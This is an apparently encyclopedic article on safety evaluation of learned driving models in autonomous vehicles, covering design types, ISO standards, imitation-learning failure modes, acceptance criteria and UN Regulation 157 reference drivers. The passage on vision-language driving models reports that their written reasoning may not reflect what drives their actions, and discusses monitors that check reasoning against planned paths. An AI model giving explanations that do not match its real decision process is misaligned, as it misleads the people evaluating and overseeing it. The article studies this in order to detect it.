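# Safety evaluation of learned driving behaviour in autonomous vehicles

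## How automated driving works, and how a learned failure differs from a broken part

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for some or all of a trip. Early systems relied on many small, specialised programs, and engineers wrote much of their logic by hand. Current systems rely largely on models trained on data. Safety evaluation of learned driving behaviour is the testing and analysis that developers and authorities use to judge whether such a vehicle drives safely enough for public roads. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver.

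Vehicle safety engineering developed to deal with parts that break, such as a leaking brake line or a dead sensor. A vehicle that uses a learned model can also do something dangerous when every part works as built, because the model handles a particular situation badly, so testing has to change to catch this kind of failure.

### One street scene, two designs

For example, a vehicle might be driving at 30 mph along a residential street when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, from in front of a delivery van stopped at the kerb, while a cyclist is coming the other way.

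In a modular system, engineers split the driving task into stages that they can test separately. The first stage is sensing. On Waymo's vehicles, lidar uses laser pulses to measure the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras capture colours and the text of signs, and radar measures speeds, even through heavy rain or fog. Perception turns these signals into a list of objects, such as a stationary van, a pedestrian walking left and an approaching cyclist. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and a speed. In this example, the cyclist rules out a swerve, so the plan is to brake in lane. Control converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. The cycle repeats many times a second.

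At 30 mph the vehicle covers 13.4 metres each second, and if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared it needs about 15 metres to stop. That leaves 10 metres, or three quarters of a second, before it must start braking. If the van hides half of the pedestrian's body and the system needs a full second to recognise her and start braking, the vehicle reaches her at about 14 mph, even though no part has failed.

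An end-to-end model does the same job by turning sensor data directly into a planned path or a steering command. Developers train the whole model on its final output, so it doesn't need an explicit "pedestrian" label at any step in between. They also don't have to write rules for how stages pass information to each other or how to weigh the pedestrian against the cyclist. However, failures are harder to diagnose. A modular system's log shows whether perception missed the pedestrian, prediction wrongly indicated that she would stop at the edge of the van, or planning accepted too small a gap. With a pure end-to-end model, the evaluator has only the input and the output, and has to vary the input to find out what mattered.

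Either design can contain a learned driving policy, meaning a model fitted to data that determines, or helps determine, how the vehicle moves. The main developers differ in how much of the driving they give to one model. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of end-to-end systems. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Wayve trains a single model for the entire driving task and that Tesla scrapped its older modular code. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that the modular approach had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

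Waymo's design falls between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and another that interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road. The second is a vision-language model (a model trained on images and text together). Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's own path. The components exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the model learns in training, and Waymo can train all of them together, as with an end-to-end model. But the system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts that other software can check. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same arrangement, with one decoder producing both driving actions and predictions.

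Waymo also runs a separate validation layer on the vehicle, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The company describes that layer as AI-based too, so an evaluator has to test both the layer and the system that proposes the paths.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. This is a competitor's judgement, and neither the interview nor the accompanying blog post includes test results comparing the two designs. Axios points out that the standards Waymo is asking for favour a company with a long head start. Evaluators can test the vehicle's final behaviour with any design, but they can test perception alone only if the system outputs objects.

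### Who is driving, and under what conditions

How much a failure matters depends on whether a human is there to correct it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the six levels of automation that the industry uses, based on the roles of the human and the driving system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot continue | Conditions of use |
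|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The most important distinction for evaluation is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human must watch and remains responsible. SAE International calls this partial driving automation and reserves "driver assistance" for Level 1, but the term is commonly used for Level 2 systems too. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a human driver watching. The levels describe the role the design gives the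 human, not what the human actually does, so a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver.

The same company can operate both supervised and unsupervised systems. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) records the launch of unsupervised Robotaxi rides in Dallas and Houston in April. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that FSD (Supervised), the system it sells to drivers, requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Its Bay Area ride service also uses the supervised version. A safe mile under supervision is evidence about the system and the human together, because the human may have corrected the system's errors.

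The stated conditions form the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer specifies that a system will work. ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving automation from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), also includes the state of the system itself, such as its computing and sensing capability. An ODD for the vehicle in the street scene might include city streets up to 45 mph, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. If snow begins to fall, a Level 4 system has to deal with that itself, for instance by pulling over and stopping. The ODD also determines the range of situations that a test programme has to represent, so a vague ODD leaves it unclear what to test.

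### Parts that break

For broken parts, the industry has ISO 26262, a series of standards on hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers first list hazardous events, such as a sudden loss of braking. They then rate each event by how severe it would be, how often the vehicle is exposed to it, and how well someone could control it (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). The ratings give an integrity level, which determines how strict the safety measures must be.

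Electronic parts fail partly at random, through wear or radiation, and engineers can measure the rate. If a camera fails once in 100,000 hours of use, the chance that it fails in any given hour is 1 in 100,000. With two cameras that fail independently, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. Redundancy therefore works well against random faults, provided that the cameras do not share something like a power supply.

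ISO 26262 also deals with systematic failures, which have a definite cause in the design. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of two program threads that wrongly access the same variable at the same time. A second copy of the program contains the same bug, and only a change to the design removes it. The idea of a repeating failure therefore predates machine learning. However, ISO 26262 treats such a failure as a departure from the system's intended behaviour, and assumes that the intended behaviour is safe.

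### Parts that work, and a vehicle that does not

ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. It covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are limits of a function that is working as built. Some are gaps in the specification. For example, if a developer never listed an uncommon road sign, the system has no proper response to it. Others are limits of technical performance, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a classifier.

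An insufficiency can remain in the software for years without causing harm. It leads to dangerous behaviour when a triggering condition, a feature of the situation, activates it. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The insufficiency is the poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign and its location caused the mistake. In the street scene, the triggering condition is a pedestrian half hidden by the van.

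If such a pedestrian appears once in 100,000 miles, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each drive 100 miles a day will meet one three times a day on average. Every vehicle runs the same software, so every one has the same weakness. Replacing the cameras does not fix it. Adding a second camera of the same type does not help either, because it "merely duplicates the same weakness", as the software vendor itemis puts it. A different kind of sensor can help if it has different limits.

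A learned failure rarely recurs in every similar scene. A small difference in light or timing between two half-hidden pedestrians may be enough for the model to respond correctly to one and not the other. An evaluator will therefore often find that the software fails in, say, 30 out of 100 versions of a scene. This rate applies only to that software in that scene. To estimate how often the failure will happen on the road, the evaluator also needs to estimate how often the scene occurs there.

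The boundary between the standards is also not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns hardware, calibration and software faults in outward-facing sensors mainly to ISO 26262, and environmental effects, such as dirt on a radar cover, to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they call for different measures.

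### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by two questions: is the scenario hazardous for this system, and does the development team know about it? *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains the aim, which is to improve the specification and the design until fewer hazardous scenarios remain, known or unknown. (SOTIF, safety of the intended functionality, is the standard's name for the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.)

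A known hazardous scenario is easier to work on than an unknown one. The team has seen the vehicle react late to the half-hidden pedestrian, so it can build tests around that scenario. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes combining the triggering condition with an operational situation and judging the vehicle's response against pass-fail criteria. In this case, the tests would include the van, the pedestrian and the oncoming cyclist, and vary their speeds and distances. If a software change removes the danger, the scenario stays on the list as known but no longer hazardous, unless a later change brings the danger back.

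A team cannot write a test for a hazardous scenario that nobody has thought of. It can only search for such scenarios by varying scenes widely and driving a great deal, then argue from the results how many remain. ISO's example of a target for such an argument is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* states the standard of proof as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones. How low that likelihood must be, and how many hours would show it, are among the hardest questions in the field.

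### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO 21448 covers learned models but includes little about their training data, which shapes them most. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both older standards to the AI elements of a vehicle. It provides a model of how errors arise in AI systems and a method for deriving safety requirements from that model. It also gives the dataset its own life cycle, in which developers specify, design, verify, validate and maintain it. If the training data include few pedestrians stepping out from in front of vans, that gap is a safety issue, just as a missing line in a specification would be. A retrained model needs to be validated and approved again before it goes back into vehicles.

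ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 complement each other. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only the first two to a model that estimates battery charge, because that system has no complex sensors. A driving system with cameras or lidar also needs ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800 excludes the analysis of vehicle-level hazards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification presupposes a vehicle-level risk limit that someone has already broken down into error rates for the AI component, and argues that no such breakdown exists for Level 3 systems. Producing one is hard because whether it is acceptable to miss a pedestrian in 1 image out of 100 depends on whether the misses occur in a row and how fast the vehicle is going. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible while the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes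 so quickly.

### Sampling situations as well as components

An engineer can estimate how often a camera fails by running a thousand cameras and counting the failures. The engineer would learn almost nothing about a functional insufficiency this way, because a thousand copies of the vehicle on one street, on one clear morning, all test the same situation. The evaluator still has to test the parts, but must also sample situations from across the ODD, including rare ones, and report how well the sample represents the roads where the vehicle will drive.

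There are two basic ways to test a model in those situations. An open-loop test compares the model's output with a recording, without letting the output change what happens next. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic does not react to the vehicle. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what it meets next, so if it brakes late for the pedestrian, it ends up closer to her with less room to stop. Both kinds of test will miss some failures, which then appear only on the road. The manufacturer may then issue a recall, a formal campaign to correct a safety defect in vehicles already in use. Because the defect is in shared software, the recall can cover the whole fleet.

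## How learned driving models fail

To choose test situations well, an evaluator needs to know how learned driving models typically fail. These failures follow from how developers train the models. Training usually starts with imitation learning, in which developers record competent drivers and fit a model to produce the driver's action at each moment from the sensor data at that moment. Developers often then use reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a position paper, describes current end-to-end systems as combining the two methods, so an evaluator has to look for the weaknesses of both.

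### Small errors that build up

A model trained to imitate recorded drivers can fail through compounding error. The recorded drivers are nearly always in the right position on the road, so the model's small errors take it to positions that the recordings barely cover. If it drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, for example, its cameras show a view that was rare in training, so its next steering command is likely to be worse.

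*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on how much worse a model trained to imitate a driver can perform than that driver. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations that the recorded driver met, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. Over a trip of T steps, the model's expected total penalty can exceed the driver's by up to T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and, at worst, every later step is bad too.

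If a model has a 0.0001 chance of a mistake at each step, the bound over 1,000 steps (100 seconds at ten decisions a second) is 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 100 bad steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number would be 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. The bound is a worst case. The chance of any mistake in 1,000 steps is about 10%, and even a model that never recovered from its first mistake would average about 48 bad steps.

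Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, in some problems, an imitation-trained model's total error grows quadratically with the length of the task. Growth is linear if the model's error rate is low in the situations it reaches itself and a competent driver who took over after a mistake could recover quickly. In their method, DAgger, the model drives, the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and these answers are added to the training data. They tried it in a racing game with a track that floats in space. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of times the car fell off the track, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the car never fell off.

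Later theory is less reassuring for vehicles, because steering and braking are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the model fits the expert's data well. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure alone cannot avoid this. These results also describe worst cases, so experiments are needed to show whether real driving models behave this way.

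In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six released end-to-end models in closed loop on 269 ordinary turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. The models passed 36% of the turns on average, although four of the six had planned 86 to 95% of turns correctly in an open-loop test. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%, depending on the simulator.

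Errors built up when one of the models drove on from its own positions. Its plan strayed more than the permitted distance from the human path in 12% of frames, compared with 2 to 3% when the researchers placed it at the human driver's recorded positions inside a junction. The researchers then rotated the vehicle by 4 degrees at the junction entry, on turns that three models otherwise passed. The models failed between a fifth and a third of these turns, but only when the rotation was towards one side, which depended on the model. A sideways shift of 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

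They also took 71 failed turns and corrected each plan for the vehicle's heading error, after which 36 of the turns succeeded. When they applied the same correction in a random direction, three succeeded. The samples are small, but both interventions suggest that heading errors inside the junction contribute to failed turns. On straight roads, most of the models steered back after drifting, so error does not grow everywhere as it does in the bound.

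DAgger also improved a lane-keeping model studied by Gao and colleagues. The model initially passed 19% of turns in one simulator, compared with 51% after training on recorded drives and 76% with DAgger. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a related mismatch in SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, which comes much closer to collisions in closed-loop driving than the vehicle in its training data did.

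To test for compounding error, an evaluator should run the same manoeuvre in closed loop from several slightly different starts and add small heading errors where the vehicle has the least room to recover.

### The right action for the wrong reason

A model can match a driver's actions and still have learned the wrong cause for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light and the braking always occur together, so a model can score well by braking only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model fails to brake for a pedestrian.

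A driving model that receives past frames can achieve a low error by repeating its last action, because a driver's action is usually close to the action a tenth of a second earlier. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. It is most dangerous when the right action suddenly changes, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The vehicle's recent motion is also harder for developers to hide from the model than a cue such as a dashboard light.

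De Haan's team cites an older experiment in which two models with the same architecture learned to drive in a near-photorealistic video game. Only one received a history of the vehicle's positions. That model predicted held-out recordings better, but it averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38 for the other and needed more than twice as many interventions. The result is consistent with causal confusion but does not prove it, because the collision counts varied widely between runs and the experiment did not isolate the cue that the model relied on.

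An evaluator can test whether a driving model relies on the wrong cue by changing only the suspected cue. For example, the test can present the same pedestrian with the car at the same current speed, once after steady driving and once after slowing down. If the model brakes in time only when the car was already slowing, it has learned to continue its own behaviour instead of responding properly to the pedestrian.

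### Shortcuts

Causal confusion is one form of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue, such as an object in the scene, that happens to work in its training data. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) studied a planner in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The planner receives exact object positions from the simulator, so perception errors cannot explain its mistakes. When the researchers moved a construction site from the vehicle's lane to the opposite one, the planner still swerved as if the site were ahead. When they left the construction sign in the lane but removed the cones behind it, the planner did not react. It had learned to change lanes for cones, but not to avoid driving into obstacles.

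*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving models on 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar change. The success rates of seven learned models fell by 22.8% on average on the altered routes. A rule-based planner's success rate fell by only 1.8%, but the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenes and gave it exact object positions. Its result shows that the scenes are solvable, but is poor evidence that hand-written planners generalise better than learned models.

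Shortcuts varied between models. In one construction scene, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0 without the cones, while the score of TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, fell from 33 to 0 without the main warning sign. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a shortcut in one model will appear in another, or that a retrained model will keep its old one. The evaluator needs one test that removes the usual cues but leaves the obstacle, and another that leaves the cues but moves the obstacle out of the way.

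### Rare objects and unfamiliar conditions

Shortcuts appear when the vehicle meets situations unlike its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. A rare object is the simplest case. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced pedestrians with animals in Fail2Drive, two of the models responded correctly more often to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles. In a more extreme scene, a wall blocked the road, in most cases printed with a photograph of a road. The scores of the four strongest learned models fell from about 100 to 0. One of these models was TransFuser++, whose lidar could measure the wall's solid surface.

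Unfamiliar manoeuvres lowered the four models' scores more than unfamiliar appearances did. The models lost 7.2% of their score on average when they only had to slow or stop for something that looked different, but 53.6% when they had to do something rare in training, such as wait at a fully blocked road or follow people walking in the lane. Evaluators who add strange objects to a test set should therefore also add scenes that require unusual responses. The percentages will not apply to commercial vehicles, because the CARLA simulator contains few kinds of obstacle and a company with a large fleet can train on far more variety.

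Physical conditions can also differ from those in training. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a controller for the J-turn, in which a vehicle reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. Language-model agents had tuned the controller through repeated simulated trials, all on dry asphalt and from one starting state. Under those conditions, its reported success rate was 90.11%.

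The new tests covered 1,152 combinations of weather, starting state, switching settings, lighting and follow-on time in CARLA. To pass, the vehicle had to turn between 170 and 190 degrees while the controller was active and have nearly stopped rotating and sliding during the last half second. It completed the turn in 215 trials and passed in 195, or 16.9% of the total. Most of the drop in success rate came from the changed conditions, since only 20 trials failed because of the extra requirement that the vehicle settle.

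The 16.9% pass rate reflects more than wet or foggy roads, because the tests also varied the speed and heading at which the controller switches between phases. Six of the twelve combinations of those settings never passed, and the best passed 56.2% of its trials. No trial passed if the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the vehicle, probably because the suspension was still settling, which may be a peculiarity of the simulation. Without those trials, the best combination passed 54 of 72, or 75%, still well below the reported figure.

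Fog had the lowest acceptance rate, at 4.9%, but the vehicle was already rolling at the start of those trials, so the researchers could not separate the effect of fog from that of the rolling start. They also made two J-turns with a real vehicle, both within 10 degrees of 180, but the simulated tyre forces were higher than any tyre could produce. The study is stronger evidence for testing outside the training conditions than for any particular failure rate.

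### Objectives that conflict

A driving model has to avoid collisions, make progress, obey the law and keep passengers comfortable. These aims sometimes conflict, so a training score has to weigh them. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for each second saved and takes away 1,000 for a collision. Squeezing past a parked van before an oncoming cyclist arrives saves 5 seconds and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. The expected score is 5 − 1 = 4, so training favours the risky pass. It would favour waiting only if the chance of a collision were above 1 in 200.

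A larger penalty for unsafe driving changes how much risk the model takes, but it may also make the model wait when it could safely proceed. The average score can look good whether the model takes too much risk or waits too often. Evaluators should therefore report collisions, delays and rule violations separately, and create scenes where the model cannot do well on all three.

A score can also leave out something that matters. The J-turn controller's training score penalised errors in the final heading, collisions and jerky motion, but did not measure whether the vehicle had settled, so a vehicle could score well while still sliding. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also compared their acceptance test with a looser score that counted the heading after the controller had handed back control. One setting ranked best on the looser score, with 54.2% success, but never passed the stricter test because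 the vehicle typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way. At least one acceptance criterion should therefore come from outside the training objective.

### Turning the list into test obligations

Hazard analysis connects these failure modes to specific tests. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as control problems. The analyst starts with a hazard and asks which control actions could lead to it. An action can be unsafe because the controller omits it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for the wrong length of time. The analyst then looks for the triggering conditions, as defined in ISO 21448, that make the unsafe action more likely, and tests must vary each of these conditions.

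Chandra Shekar and colleagues applied this chain to the J-turn. One hazard was an incomplete turn. The unsafe control action was switching phases too early or too late, and the conditions to vary were the starting state and the switching thresholds. The table below applies it to the street from the previous section, where the vehicle travels at 30 mph and must start braking within 0.75 seconds of the pedestrian stepping out.

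| Failure mode | Unsafe control action | What the test varies | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Steers back too little in the turn at the end of the street | Heading at the junction entry, up to 4 degrees either way | Stays on the road from every start |
| Causal confusion | Brakes late because it was driving steadily | Recent motion, with the same current speed and pedestrian | Starts braking within 0.75 seconds |
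| Shortcut | Fails to stop for roadworks | Cones and signs, with the obstacle left in place | Stops, or passes with a safe gap |
| Rare object | Fails to brake for an animal | Species, size and posture | Starts braking within 0.75 seconds |
| Conflicting objectives | Passes the van in front of the cyclist | Length of the delay and distance to the cyclist | Waits whenever the gap is below the limit |

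A driving model might learn a shortcut, as the PlanT 2.0 planner did when it reacted to cones and ignored the obstacle. The hazard is that the vehicle approaches an obstacle too fast to stop, and the unsafe action is the model's failure to brake. The triggering condition is an obstacle without cones, so the evaluator should test that scene in closed loop. The same analysis applies to end-to-end and modular systems because it concerns the steering and braking that the model outputs.

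Varying one condition at a time can miss failures. Turning further before counter-steering helped the J-turn controller when it was reversing at 10 metres per second, but prevented the turn at 6 metres per second. The test obligations should therefore include combinations of conditions. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can also omit hazards, as when Chandra Shekar's team left out sensing errors and other road users, and it does not provide the pass limits for the tests.

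### Whether a model's explanation is the real reason

Some vision-language driving models generate written reasoning before they produce a path, but the path may not depend on that reasoning. If the text gives a pedestrian as the reason for slowing, the pedestrian may not be the actual cause. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, gives two explanations. In some designs, the text and the path come from the same visual features, and the text has no effect on the path. In designs that do feed the text into the path, training can still produce a model that does not use the text, because going directly from image to path is easier.

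In Fail2Drive tests where pedestrians were walking in its lane, SimLingo often planned to slow down, but its explanation described following a car or cyclist that did not exist. An evaluator who read only the explanation would have misunderstood the scene. SimLingo collided with the pedestrians in 87% of these tests.

Researchers have begun to test directly whether a driving model's stated reasoning controls its planned path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) measures how changes in the reasoning affect the path. If the text changes from "yield to the pedestrian" to "the road is clear" and the path stays the same, the text was not controlling the path. The paper also removes from the image an object that the model's reasoning had identified, then has the model produce new reasoning and a new path. If the vehicle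 still brakes after a pedestrian is removed, something else was causing the braking.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks, during driving, whether a model's reasoning agrees with its path. A mismatch is a useful warning, but agreement doesn't show that the reasoning caused the path, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for a decision it reached another way. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) tries to strengthen the link during training by adding a reward for faithful reasoning to the usual reward for an accurate path. It uses another AI model to judge the result, so that model's errors affect the measurement.

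A closer link between a driving model's stated reasoning and its actions would make the explanation more informative, but a wrong description could then produce a wrong action. For now, evaluators should treat the stated reasoning as a hypothesis about the cause of an action and test it by changing the scene.

### What an incident reveals about its cause

Public records of crashes and recalls seldom show whether the failed component was learned or hand-written. A software update that corrects a defect could contain a retrained model, a new rule or both. Hand-written planners can also plan dangerously. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) found dangerous planning in Baidu Apollo, an open-source Level 4 system. Its planner assigns each moment to one of 14 types of scene, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights, and then runs a programmed sequence of steps.

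Researchers ran 20,635 simulated cases and found 520 hazardous behaviours, including collisions and vehicles that got stuck. They manually traced these to 15 root causes and wrote patches for four of them, which eliminated those problems. From outside, a vehicle stuck because of a flaw in the tested code could look the same as one whose learned model stalls at a junction, as some models did in the turning tests by Gao and colleagues.

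A crash or recall is weak evidence about learned driving unless the developer or an investigator identifies which component failed. Counts of such events cannot show whether learned planners are more dangerous than hand-written ones. Learned and hand-written components may also contribute to the same crash. To support a claim about cause, an investigator needs the logged inputs and outputs and the exact software version. The investigator should then replay the event, changing one component at a time, to see which change prevents the failure.

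## Deciding what counts as safe enough

An evaluator has to decide which results count as a pass before testing starts, because a developer who picks the standard after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the vehicle meets. The evaluator can require the vehicle to crash less often than human drivers overall, to pose no unreasonable risk in any class of situation, to obey traffic law, or to do at least as well as a careful driver in each scenario. A vehicle can meet one of these acceptance criteria and fail another.

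### Overall risk and risk by class

A driving system has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Fleet crash rates are the main evidence for this. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than matching a careful driver.

Suppose human drivers have 200 injury crashes in 100 million miles on a city's streets, and an automated fleet has 100 over the same distance. Suppose also that the crashes fall into three classes.

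| Class of situation | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Following and changing lanes | 120 | 40 |
| Junctions | 70 | 40 |
| Pedestrian emerging from behind a stopped vehicle | 10 | 20 |
| All injury crashes | 200 | 100 |

The fleet has half as many crashes as human drivers, so it has a positive risk balance if every crash counts equally. But it injures 20 pedestrians who step out from behind stopped vehicles, compared with 10 for human drivers. If the evaluator had set the human figure as the limit for that class, the fleet would fail.

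The fleet's benefit also depends on how severe the crashes are. If 1 in 10 of the pedestrian crashes causes a serious injury, compared with 1 in 100 of the others, the benefit almost disappears, because human drivers cause 2.9 serious injuries and the fleet causes 2.8.

Keeping this fleet off the road would mean 100 more injury crashes for every 100 million miles, which is the argument for using the overall criterion alone. But the ten additional injured pedestrians gain nothing from the crashes avoided elsewhere, and people disagree about whether a benefit to one group can make up for harm to another. A developer can often avoid the choice by narrowing the ODD, for example by keeping the fleet away from school streets at drop-off time until it has fixed the problem.

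Limits for each class also have a statistical weakness. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers in each of 20 classes, chance alone would make it look worse in about half of them. The evaluator should therefore define the classes and the permitted margins before looking at the data.

### Traffic law

Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a Waymo vehicle drove past a stopped school bus with its stop arm out while students were getting off. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency considered earlier similar incidents likely. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency opened a recall query, its term for a check on an earlier recall, covering 2,895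 Waymo vehicles.

A legal requirement is easy to test when the law is precise, as with a school bus's stop arm or a speed limit. But a vehicle can drive at the speed limit past a row of parked cars with children on the pavement and still be going too fast. Comparing the vehicle with a careful driver is meant to cover such cases.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

A reference driver model calculates what a defined careful human would have done in the same situation. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, as the first global regulation on approving automated driving systems. The regulation covers Level 3 systems that keep a vehicle in its lane on motorways.

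Annex 3 of *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), offers two reference driver models as guidance and applies them to three situations: another vehicle cuts in ahead, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If the modelled driver would have avoided the collision, the collision counts as preventable, and the automated vehicle has to avoid it too.

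One works with fixed thresholds. For a vehicle cutting in, it has these steps:

1. The modelled driver ignores sideways movement of up to 0.375 metres from the centre of the other vehicle's lane, because drivers normally wander that much.
2. Once the other vehicle moves further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. The driver then takes 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared. The driver brakes only if the vehicles would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds.

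Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 30 km/h moves into its path from the next lane. The gap shrinks by 8.3 metres each second, so it shrinks by 9.6 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the modelled driver brakes. It shrinks by another 7 metres while the driver slows to 30 km/h. The modelled driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap was at least about 16.5 metres when the other car left its normal position in its lane.

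The automated vehicle fails if it hits the car when the gap was 18 metres. If the gap was 15 metres, the collision counts as unpreventable, although UNECE expects automated vehicles to avoid some collisions that a human could not.

The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes in proportion to the risk. It first checks whether the other vehicle could move into the automated vehicle's path before the automated vehicle has passed it. It then calculates a safe distance and an unsafe distance from the automated vehicle's speed v and the other vehicle's speed u, in metres per second:

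- safe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2
- unsafe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7)

The 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds. The 4 and the 6 are the automated vehicle's comfortable and maximum braking, and the 7 is the other vehicle's maximum braking, all in metres per second squared. The final 2 is the gap in metres that should remain when both vehicles have stopped.

With the same two vehicles, the safe distance is 44 metres and the unsafe distance is 31. The model subtracts 2 metres from the actual gap before comparing it with these distances, so it starts braking gently when the gap falls below about 46 metres and reaches comfortable braking at 33. At 40 metres it brakes at 1.8 metres per second squared. A second calculation, for imminent collisions, adds harder braking below 15 metres. By comparison, the threshold model does not brake until the gap is below 17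 metres.

### Testing the UN models against real drivers

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) note in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation gives no sources for the threshold model's values, although a Japanese industry document provides some background. The only earlier assessment they found applied the models to ordinary motorway traffic filmed by drones. They instead tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their own routes.

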